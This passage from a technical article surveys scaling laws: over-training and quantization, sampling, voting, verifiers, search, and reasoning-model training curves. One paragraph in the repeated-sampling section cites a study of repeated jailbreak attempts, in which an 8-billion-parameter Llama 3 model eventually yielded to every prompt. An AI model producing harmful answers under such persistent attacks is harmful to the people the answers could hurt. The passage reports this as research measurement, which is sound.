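where P is the number of bits and c and the γs are fitted constants. The exponents for D and N were similar, so the penalty depends mainly on tokens per parameter. Training on 1% more text cuts the data term B/D^β by β percent but raises δ by γ_D percent. Once the second change is larger, further training makes the rounded model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, though its Pythia models had trained on only 300 billion tokens.

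The learning rate is again the likely confounder. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping measured the rounding error throughout SmolLM3's training in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025). The error rose early, stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then jumped when the rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on 10 to 100 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate at the end of each run, and the error was about the same every time. When they repeated part of the 2024 precision study with a different learning-rate schedule, the penalty at 70 million parameters still grew with data, but more slowly.

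These controlled runs are good evidence that token count alone doesn't determine how much quantization harms a model. Developers still face a trade-off, because the learning-rate decay that causes the jump in quantization error also lowers the loss. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' tests, averaging the parameters of several versions of a model reduced the error, so developers have at least one way to ease the trade-off.

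### One corpus, two Llama 3 models

Meta made both choices in its Llama 3 family. It used IsoFLOP curves to choose the size of its 405-billion-parameter flagship. The model's training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. That ratio is close to optimal for training, even if Czech and colleagues are right that Meta's fit recommended somewhat too many tokens.

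The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly the same amount of text, 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A developer can also justify this choice with a scaling law, by using it to find the model that takes the least compute to serve at a given loss. Chinchilla's refitted constants, used here in place of Meta's own, give a rough estimate of the extra training compute. Training the small model took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters, trained on 640 billion tokens, would have reached the same predicted loss with 1.3 × 10²³. The small model saves about 52 billion operations on every token served, so it makes up for the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens. If extra text helps less than the formula predicts, break-even comes later.

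A model has to serve fewer tokens to break even than to be the best choice. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would minimize lifetime compute for that loss only if the model served about 190 trillion tokens. Meta may have expected that much use, or it may have given speed, memory and the price of generation more weight than a count of operations does.

### Total and active parameters

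A mixture-of-experts model has two ratios of training tokens to parameters, because each token uses only some of the parameters. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 20 billion, would have 25 tokens per total parameter and 500 per active parameter if it were trained on 10 trillion tokens. It looks close to Chinchilla's recommendation when all parameters are counted, but heavily over-trained when only the active ones are.

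Neither figure can replace D/N in Chinchilla's formula. Training and serving compute both depend on active parameters, so the break-even point is still three times the training tokens. But the inactive experts also store what the model has learned, so the loss also depends on the total count. Using the active count in the size term understates the model's capacity, and using the total count in 6ND overstates its compute by a factor of 20 in this example. A scaling law for these models must include both counts, and the best ratio may not be near 20 tokens per parameter by either count.

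To serve the model, the chips must hold all 400 billion parameters in memory, and when many users send requests at once, their tokens together use most of the experts. Serving it therefore usually costs more than serving a dense model of 20 billion parameters, though less than serving a dense one of 400 billion. It gives developers another way to reduce compute per token, besides over-training a small dense model.

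### What released ratios reveal

All the models below are dense, so the ratios are at least comparable in that respect.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2023 | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
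| Llama 3 (largest) | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 (small) | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Apertus | 2025 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |

The counts for Apertus and SmolLM3 come from Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, and those for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 come from *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Llama 2's ratio is about 290 tokens per parameter, or about 14 times Chinchilla's 20, though that paper mistakenly describes it as about 290 times the recommended ratio.

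A ratio of hundreds or thousands of training tokens per parameter strongly suggests that the developer wanted a model that is cheap to run, but it doesn't show whose costs the developer meant to reduce. Anyone can download these open models, so much of the saving goes to users who paid nothing for the training. A developer might also over-train just to offer the best model that fits on a single graphics card. Cerebras, by contrast, trained Cerebras-GPT to test compute-optimal training on public data.

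The ratios developers choose are weak evidence of where the optimum is. GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter reflected the beliefs of 2020, and the model's success didn't show that those beliefs were right. More text keeps lowering the loss at any ratio tested so far, so a developer with a large corpus and spare compute has reason to continue well past the training optimum. A developer may also train every size in a family on the same corpus, which gives the smallest model the highest ratio. Only runs that vary N and D at a fixed compute budget can locate the optimum, and a released model is usually a single run.

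The leading closed laboratories don't publish parameter and token counts for their flagship models. Outside estimates of training compute give only the product of N and D, so they can't be used to recover either value. If GPT-6 Astra is treated as one dense training run, its compute estimate is equally consistent with 2.8 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter and with 560 billion parameters at 500 tokens per parameter, or 280 trillion tokens.

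## Sampling and search experiments with a fixed model

To measure the effect of inference-time compute, researchers keep the trained model fixed and vary only the compute used for each answer, usually in one of five ways.

| Method | What the extra compute produces | How the final answer is chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent attempts | Many complete answers to one question | No choice: the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct |
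| Majority voting | Many complete answers | The most common answer wins |
| Selection by a verifier | Many complete answers, plus a score or test result for each | The best score wins (best-of-N), or the first answer to pass |
| Step-by-step search | Many partial answers, with only the promising ones continued | A vote or score among the finished answers |
| Sequential revision | Repeated rewrites of an earlier answer | The last answer, or a vote or score over all of them |

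Independent attempts measure coverage, which is the most that voting or a verifier could get out of the same attempts.

### Thousands of attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The tests were GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), the harder MATH set, MATH problems restated for a proof checker, programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Lite (300 issues from real software projects). Coverage kept rising with more attempts in almost every case. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the contest problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, but no Pythia model solved any contest problems, even in 10,000 attempts.

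They fitted coverage c after k attempts with

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are both negative. In other words, −log c falls as a power law in k. When coverage is high, −log c is almost the same as the failure rate, 1 − c. The curve fitted most models and tasks well but was clearly off for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on formal proofs, and the team described these laws as less exact than those for training.

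On SWE-bench Lite, each attempt was a whole session in which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct searched and edited the project's code. It solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the same price per attempt, 250 DeepSeek attempts per issue would cost $540.

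The comparison between 56% and 43% favors repeated sampling because the benchmark's own tests picked out the successful attempts. A programmer facing an open issue wouldn't have all of those tests, since some were added with the real fix. The tests also gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of the issues, though dropping those issues hardly changed the findings.

### Why the average follows a power law

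If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. At p = 10%, about 1 in 200 series of 50 attempts fails completely. A power law falls much more slowly, so a failure rate that follows one needs an explanation.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the power law by the spread of difficulty across problems. They confirmed on the 2024 data that the failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Across a benchmark, though, the easy problems soon stop contributing failures, and the remaining failures come from problems with tiny success rates. They proved that the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) at large k if the density of single-attempt success rates, p, is proportional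 to p^(b−1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

Take b = 0.3 and let the density be 0.3·p^(−0.7) over the whole range from 0 to 1. The average failure rate is then

∫ (1 − p)^k · 0.3·p^(−0.7) dp ≈ 0.90·k^(−0.3)

for large k. Every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves it.

| Attempts | Average coverage | Coverage if every problem had the average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
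| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 55.9% | 92.7% |
| 100 | 77.5% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | nearly 100% |

The last column shows the prediction based on the average score alone. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this prediction is always too high when problems differ in difficulty.

In this example, a quarter of the problems have a success rate below 1%. If the benchmark's designers removed them, the same model's failure rate after 1,000 attempts would drop from 11% to less than 0.005%, and the power law would disappear. The exponent therefore depends on the set of problems as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues found a real case in data on jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps trying to get a harmful answer. Most of the models followed a power law in the number of tries. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was jailbroken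 faster than any power law would predict, because every prompt eventually worked on it, leaving no tail of very resistant prompts.

The model matters too, since p is its success rate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, −log c falls more steeply with k for models trained with more compute. Brown and colleagues had instead found that curves within a model family were similar in shape but shifted sideways, which would leave the exponent unchanged. It isn't clear which pattern is more general.

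### Forecasting coverage from a few attempts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why extending a straight line through the early part of the coverage curve on logarithmic axes is a poor way to forecast coverage at large k. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent. The early part can also show the wrong exponent for large k. If failure is A/k^α + B/k^β, with A much larger than B but α larger than β, the first term dominates at small k and the second at large k.

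Their alternative fits the success rates themselves with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that includes the example above. It also gives extra attempts to the problems not yet solved, because those determine the tail. With 10,000 attempts in total for a data set, it predicted the coverage measured with 10,000 attempts per problem more accurately than earlier methods did.

Any such forecast still depends on an assumption about problems the model has hardly ever solved. Problems with success rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 look the same after 16 attempts, since the model almost always fails every attempt at either. A thousand attempts would solve the first 63% of the time and the second 1% of the time. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per problem generally determine coverage only for up to n attempts,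 and that adding problems doesn't help.

They used the 2024 data to calculate the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts consistent with the results of 16 attempts per problem. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, the highest rate was more than 2,600 times the lowest. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the smallest ratio was 1.5. With 64 attempts, the range on MATH narrowed to about 3%, so a moderate number of extra attempts can make the estimate much more precise. The beta fit could still fail, and in one version of the analysis it understated the remaining failures on GSM8K by a factor of at least 85.

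### From coverage to a correct answer

A user usually needs one answer, and choosing it by voting takes the least compute. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting approaches a ceiling exponentially fast. That ceiling is the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, adding votes lowers accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote of three is right 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2%, even though at least one of the 101 attempts is almost certainly right. Bay and Yearick conclude that votes settle within a few dozen attempts.

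Brown and colleagues measured the gap on MATH with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing answers by voting, by a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and by a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement in accuracy among the three was from 40.5% to 41.4%. When the team read 105 correct GSM8K solutions from the same model, over 90% had valid reasoning, so few were lucky guesses with nothing in them for a verifier to recognize. They didn't do the same check on MATH, where lucky guesses may still explain part of the gap.

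Wrong answers can pass tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry HumanEval tasks until a program passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that converted every number to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the larger set, which included decimals.

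More attempts don't make the first program to pass the tests more likely to be correct. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing anyway, the first program to pass is correct one time in three, however many attempts it took. Weaker models produced more of these false positives, and some could not have matched a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited retries.

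Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program one point and subtracted four for each faulty program that passed. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested, even though the score ignored compute. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be faulty. Without the penalty, extra attempts never lower the score. A proof checker avoids the problem, as long as the formal statement matches what the user meant.

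When a task has no tests, another language model can score the attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scoring scales, repeated scoring and separate criteria improve selection. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined 36 command-line tasks from the earlier paper's data, each with five runs that included both successes and failures. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the scorer, the median score gap was 0.049, and on 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. Scores this close can still rank the runs correctly if they are steady, but a little noise can change the order, which is probably why repeated scoring helps.

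### Small models with search

Search applies a verifier earlier, before the model uses compute to finish a bad answer. In REBASE, a method designed by Wu and colleagues, the model writes several possible first steps, and a process reward model, which scores partial solutions, rates each one. Steps with higher scores get more continuations, and the process repeats until the planned number of solutions is complete. A vote weighted by the scores then selects the final answer.

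They tested it on 500 MATH problems with two sizes of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, and used the same kind of weighted vote for ordinary sampling.

| Model and method | Solutions per problem | Operations per problem | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters, sampling | 256 | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 45.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, search | 32 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
| 34 billion parameters, sampling | 64 | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 46.7% |
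| 34 billion parameters, search | 32 | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

The small model with search matched the large model with sampling while using about an eighth of the compute. When both models used the same method, the small one needed about half as much compute for similar accuracy. Search beat sampling on the harder problems and did about as well on the easiest two of MATH's five levels. But one type of search, Monte Carlo tree search, which tests each step by generating trial continuations, did worse than sampling at every budget because it used so much of its compute on text that never became an answer.

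These figures count only the generation of solutions. The reward model had 34 billion parameters, so by the 2N rule it takes about five times as many operations to read a token as the small Llemma takes to write one. If it reads every token once, the eightfold saving shrinks to about threefold, and instead of the twofold saving, the small model needs nearly 50% more compute. Reading text is cheaper per operation than writing it, because the chips can process many tokens at once, so the reward model's effect on price would be smaller. Even so, the case for small models depends heavily on the cost of running the reward model.

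Using Pythia models on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues also found that the best model size for a given inference budget grew roughly as C^0.84, where C is now the compute used per question. The number of tokens generated therefore grows only as about C^0.16, so most of any extra budget should go into a larger model. This is because accuracy from voting levels off early with small models. Small models still did better at modest budgets, and in the Llemma experiments the 7-billion-parameter model stayed ahead up to about 128 attempts.

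### Choosing a strategy by difficulty

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether the best method depends on the question. They ran Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 MATH questions and sorted the questions into five equal groups by difficulty for that model, measured by how many of 2,048 attempts at each question it got right.

The first experiment compared best-of-N with two kinds of search. Beam search keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step and continues each of them in several ways. Lookahead search also generates a few more steps before scoring each partial solution. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind it as the budget approached 256 attempts. Lookahead search generally performed worst at a given budget.

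On the two easiest groups of questions, beam search got worse as its budget grew. It consistently beat best-of-N on the next two groups, and no method helped much on the hardest. Strong search finds answers that the verifier wrongly scores highly, such as solutions that end in repetitive, empty steps or stop after one or two steps. On easy questions, the model's first answers are often right already, so search can improve few of them and has more right answers to replace with wrong ones.

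For sequential revision, the team fine-tuned the model on wrong answers followed by a right one, because asking a model to correct itself had worked poorly. Accuracy rose with each revision and kept rising beyond the four earlier answers used in training. But about 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the team used a vote or a verifier to choose an answer from the whole chain. Using the entire budget for revisions worked best on easy questions, while hard ones did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts, perhaps because the first approach was more often hopeless.

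Choosing the best setting for each difficulty group reduced the number of attempts needed by up to a factor of four. With search, 16 attempts did nearly as well as best-of-N with 64. With revisions, 64 attempts did better than best-of-N with 256. These figures exclude the 2,048 attempts per question used to measure difficulty, eight times the largest budget in the comparison. Sorting the questions by the verifier's scores instead of the correct answers worked nearly as well, but it still required those attempts. The fourfold saving therefore assumes that difficulty can be estimated with little compute.

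The last experiment compared extra inference with a model about 14 times larger. Let M be 14, D the number of training tokens, and R the number of tokens generated in service divided by D. The larger model needs M·(6ND + 2NDR) operations over its lifetime. If the smaller one spends x times its normal inference compute, it needs 6ND + x·2NDR. Setting the two equal gives

x = M + 3(M − 1)/R

| R | Inference compute available to the small model, relative to one answer |
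| --- | --- |
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The large amount of compute saved in training can be divided among the model's answers, so a heavily used model has less extra compute for each one.

On easy questions, extra inference generally beat the larger model. On medium questions, it usually did so when R was low. The larger model was usually better on the hardest questions, and with heavy use it was better across more of the difficulty range. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining and inference compute are not interchangeable one for one.

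The comparison also favored the small model in some respects. The larger model was trained on the same amount of text, although scaling data equally with model size would have given it more, and it answered each question only once. The formula also omits the compute used to run the verifier and to do the special fine-tuning.

### Follow-ups on newer models

Later work also finds no single best strategy. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best choice depends on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the question. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was best in every case.

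In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) priced every step, including selection. They ran five cheap models on 350 tasks and compared the results with single answers from Claude Opus 5.5. All five models already reason at length before answering. They generated at most three full candidates per problem, so the study covers practical budgets rather than coverage at large sample counts.

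The programming results show how much depends on selection. There were 100 problems and five models, or 500 cases.

| Method | Correct submissions out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt | 419 |
| Three attempts, same model chooses | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first program if the model fails to choose | 437 |
| Three attempts, most sample tests passed | 453 |
| At least one of the three correct | 457 |

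The sample tests are the few examples printed with each problem, so they would be available in real use. Using them to choose a program recovered almost all of the coverage and cost 12% to 49% less than asking the model to choose. Most of the apparent harm from extra sampling came from cases where the model returned no usable choice. GLM-5 generated a correct program for 88 problems but submitted one for only 55.

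In mathematics, where there was no code to run, having the model make three attempts and choose one raised accuracy by an average of four percentage points. Voting on the same attempts cost 12% to 21% less and gave 182 correct answers, compared with 186 when the model chose, a difference that could be due to chance.

Revision barely changed scores in mathematics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 46 to 48 correct answers out of 60, and Qwen3-Next went from 31 to 30. Unlike the model in the 2024 experiment, these models had no special training in revision. On office-style tasks carried out through apps, where a wrong action can't simply be undone, regular self-review lowered DeepSeek's score from 78 to 55 out of 160.

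Yang and colleagues found only limited support for replacing a strong model with repeated attempts from a cheap one. In mathematics, Opus solved 57 of 60 problems for 10.3 cents each, while DeepSeek, with three attempts and a selection step, solved 52 for 17.6 cents each, or 8.8 cents at its off-peak price. In programming, GPT-OSS-120B solved 91 of 100 problems with one attempt and 97 with two, at 5.2 cents a problem for two attempts, but DeepSeek solved 99 with one attempt per problem, for 1.3 cents each.

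## Experiments on models trained to reason at length

A reasoning model uses extra compute within a single answer, because its training has made longer reasoning produce better answers. In voting, search and revision, a procedure outside the model controls the extra compute.

### How checkable rewards lengthen answers

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, describes a typical set-up. Each update uses 48 math problems with 16 attempts at each. An attempt scores +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, minus the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt counts as +1.5 and each wrong one as −0.5.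 Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped reach the answer.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can write any amount of text first. If attempts that check a step or abandon a bad approach succeed more often, training reinforces those habits, which use more tokens. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), rewarding correct final answers during training encouraged DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to search for a solution in its own text. Answers can grow so long that training becomes unstable. Khatri and colleagues therefore stopped the reasoning after 12,288 tokens and made the model answer.

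The compute used for this training and the number of tokens per answer therefore tend to rise together. More training makes longer answers useful, and longer answers increase the compute needed for each update. By the 2N and 6ND rules, generating the attempts takes a quarter of the arithmetic, and learning from them takes the rest. But Khatri and colleagues assigned 64 of their 80 GPUs to generation, because chips generate text inefficiently.

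### OpenAI's two curves

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, the model that made this approach famous. It plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard 15-question American high-school math exam, against reinforcement-learning compute and against compute per answer. In both plots, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The full o1 model averaged 74% with one attempt per question and 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers. OpenAI did not release that model at the time, but it did release an early version, o1-preview, which averaged 45% with one attempt and 57% with 64.

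The compute axes on OpenAI's o1 chart had no numbers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated from the spacing that each covered about a 100-fold range. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with compute per answer and from 33% to 66% with training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training axis probably excludes pretraining, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pretraining, and such models would be unlikely to reach the 25% on AIME shown in the chart.

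A straight line on this kind of plot means that equal gains require multiplying compute by the same factor. At 60 percentage points per 100-fold increase, each 10-point gain takes about 2.2 times as much compute. If the model uses one unit of compute per answer at 20%, going from 20% to 30% takes 1.2 more units, and going from 70% to 80% takes 54 more.

The line must bend before it reaches 100%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same end points shows how little the published range says about where:

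| Compute per answer | Straight line | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 110% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 140% | 98% |

Between 1 and 100 units, the two curves differ by at most two percentage points. A few measurements from one short exam can't show which one fits better, or rule out an S-curve that levels off at 90%. The slope also depends on how much the exam's problems vary in the amount of reasoning they need. If they all needed about the same amount, accuracy would jump once the model had enough tokens. The more they vary, the more gradually accuracy rises.

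### The case for a third axis, and its price

Proponents thought the second plot showed a new way to turn compute into ability. *o1 a technical primer* says the original scaling laws showed how to use training compute to get better predictions, and the new ones show how to use inference compute to get "better decisions". In this view, o1 has learned to search for solutions within its reasoning, without a separate search program. OpenAI added that the constraints on this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining. One difference is that it needs problems with checkable answers rather than ever more text.

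In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Ord objected that the logarithmic axis makes the results look better than they are. Needing exponentially more compute for steady gains is typical of brute force. Coverage from repeated sampling also looks straight on such a plot between about 20% and 80%, so the shape alone doesn't show that o1 does better than repeated sampling. Ord guessed that it does, but wanted evidence in the form of a steeper slope or a higher plateau than brute force reaches over the same range of compute.

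The later essay applied the argument to reinforcement learning. The training curve is about half as steep as the inference curve, so Ord estimated that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more training compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute. A chart for o1's successor, o3, fits this estimate: accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as training compute increases by four orders of magnitude. These slopes come from company charts for one kind of exam. OpenAI also didn't report how long the answers were along the training curve, so some of the improvement may come from longer answers rather than from training alone.

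*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) acknowledges that pretraining has diminishing returns too. With an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. If pretraining was still worthwhile, reasoning may be too, even though its gains are plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis. The two scales aren't directly comparable, though, because a small reduction in loss can greatly change what a model can do.

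A stronger part of the objection is that longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord notes that these costs, unlike those of training, "can't be made up in volume". Reinforcement learning also added little to total training compute mainly because it started small. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. A tenfold increase from that level adds about a third to total training compute, but the next tenfold increase more than triples the total.

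Another reply is that some of the rising cost comes from larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* would count a gain as inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge. An agent that does a ten-hour task for ten times the cost of a one-hour task has not run into diminishing returns. In a comment on that post, Ord said the data were even more favourable at low budgets, where the length of task some models could complete grew as roughly the fifth power of compute before returns worsened. Ord's objection therefore applies best to extra tokens spent on the same task, which is what the o1 plot measured.

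### Forcing a model to keep thinking

OpenAI published no method, so outside researchers had to build their own test. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a Google model's worked reasoning on 1,000 questions, without reinforcement learning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. They then controlled the length of the model's reasoning with a technique they called budget forcing. They shortened the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, which forced the model to answer, and lengthened it by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its work.

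Extending the reasoning raised accuracy on AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems on a 30-problem test. Blocking the marker that ends the reasoning twice and adding "Wait" gained one problem, while blocking it twice without adding a word gained none. Accuracy on the MATH problems stayed at 93%. Gains levelled off after six extensions, partly because the model fell into repetitive loops, and its context window set a further limit. The evidence that cutting reasoning short lowers accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that extending it past the model's natural stopping point helps.

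Other ways of controlling length did worse. Stating a limit in the prompt failed because the model couldn't count its tokens reliably. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead resampled until an answer fit under a limit, accuracy fell as the limit rose. They suspected that short answers came from attempts that started on the right track, and long ones from attempts that went wrong and had to backtrack. If so, any comparison of naturally short and long answers is hard to interpret, because mistakes make answers longer.

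### A training law with a ceiling

For the training curve, the best controlled evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the success rate R after compute C with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain is achieved, and B is the steepness of the curve. Unlike the straight line in the o1 plots, this curve can't rise above its ceiling, which may be well below 100%.

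An S-shaped curve makes sense for this kind of training. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, each one scores exactly the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 1% or 99%, only about 15% of problems give a mixed result, but with a rate of 50% nearly all do. Learning should therefore be slow at first, fastest in the middle, and slow again near the top.

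A power law with a ceiling has the form R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. It agrees with the S-curve at high compute, where the S-curve's gap to its ceiling also shrinks as a power of C. At lower compute, plotted on a logarithmic axis, the power law is steepest at the start and then flattens, while the S-curve steepens before it flattens. A power law fitted to a run that is still in the steep middle part of the S-curve can therefore greatly overestimate how high R will rise.

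That happened in the team's largest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted both forms to the first half:

| GPU-hours used in the fit | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The actual run levelled off at about 0.65. This is good evidence for the S-curve, but the extrapolation again covers only one doubling of compute, and the test problems were held out from the same collection as the training problems. The team also extrapolated the curve for a larger mixture-of-experts model from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, just under a threefold increase. They left out the first 1,500 hours of each run, when success rose quickly, so they tested the formula's slow start least.

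B was about 1.7 in the large run. At that value, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about five times more compute, and 98% of the gain is reached by ten times C_mid. This is much shorter than a 10,000-fold climb because the formula holds the model, data and method fixed, and changing them moves the ceiling. In one set-up, doing the final layer's calculations more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, and the mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer who keeps making such changes could move from one S-curve to the next and see something like a long straight line, though OpenAI has not said whether o1's curve came about that way.

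Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line in log compute. They fitted both to the first 200 updates of two training runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained for 150 more. Both forms fitted the early results almost perfectly. Over the last 150 updates, the run trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on math and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for math but less so for coding and planning. A developer can thus forecast the skill that a run trains directly better than those it might improve indirectly.

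### Longer answers or better ones

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate at the same answer length, or it can enable the model to use more tokens productively. Only the second raises the price of an answer. Ord found that when developers first turned ordinary models into reasoning models, most of the gain came from longer reasoning. In one example, accuracy rose somewhat at the original length, and rose much more as the reasoning grew about 30 times longer. But training continued to improve accuracy at a given length. For example, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had used about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Other differences between the two models may explain part of this improvement.

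In *Budget Internalization* (2026), models trained under a fixed token budget became more accurate near that budget and wrote shorter answers, but they gained little from larger budgets afterward. Making them spend more tokens did not restore the lost scaling. Khatri and colleagues found that raising the length limit in training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher performance ceiling. Developers can therefore train a model to give good short answers or to keep improving with larger token budgets, but the first goal seems to limit the second somewhat.

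Experiments that cap tokens can also make unfinished answers look like a lack of ability. When *Budget Internalization* made the original model give an answer at 4,000 tokens instead of counting unfinished work as wrong, accuracy rose by 9 percentage points on AIME, 15 on programming problems and 56 on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. At low caps, much of the apparent benefit of more thinking came from reaching an answer at all.

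Even at equal length, higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model can solve more problems. Cheng and colleagues often found higher accuracy in one attempt but lower coverage across 1,024 attempts, especially in math. The trained model used an average of 2.7 distinct approaches per question, compared with 3.2. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, both measures rose, single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%.

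### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

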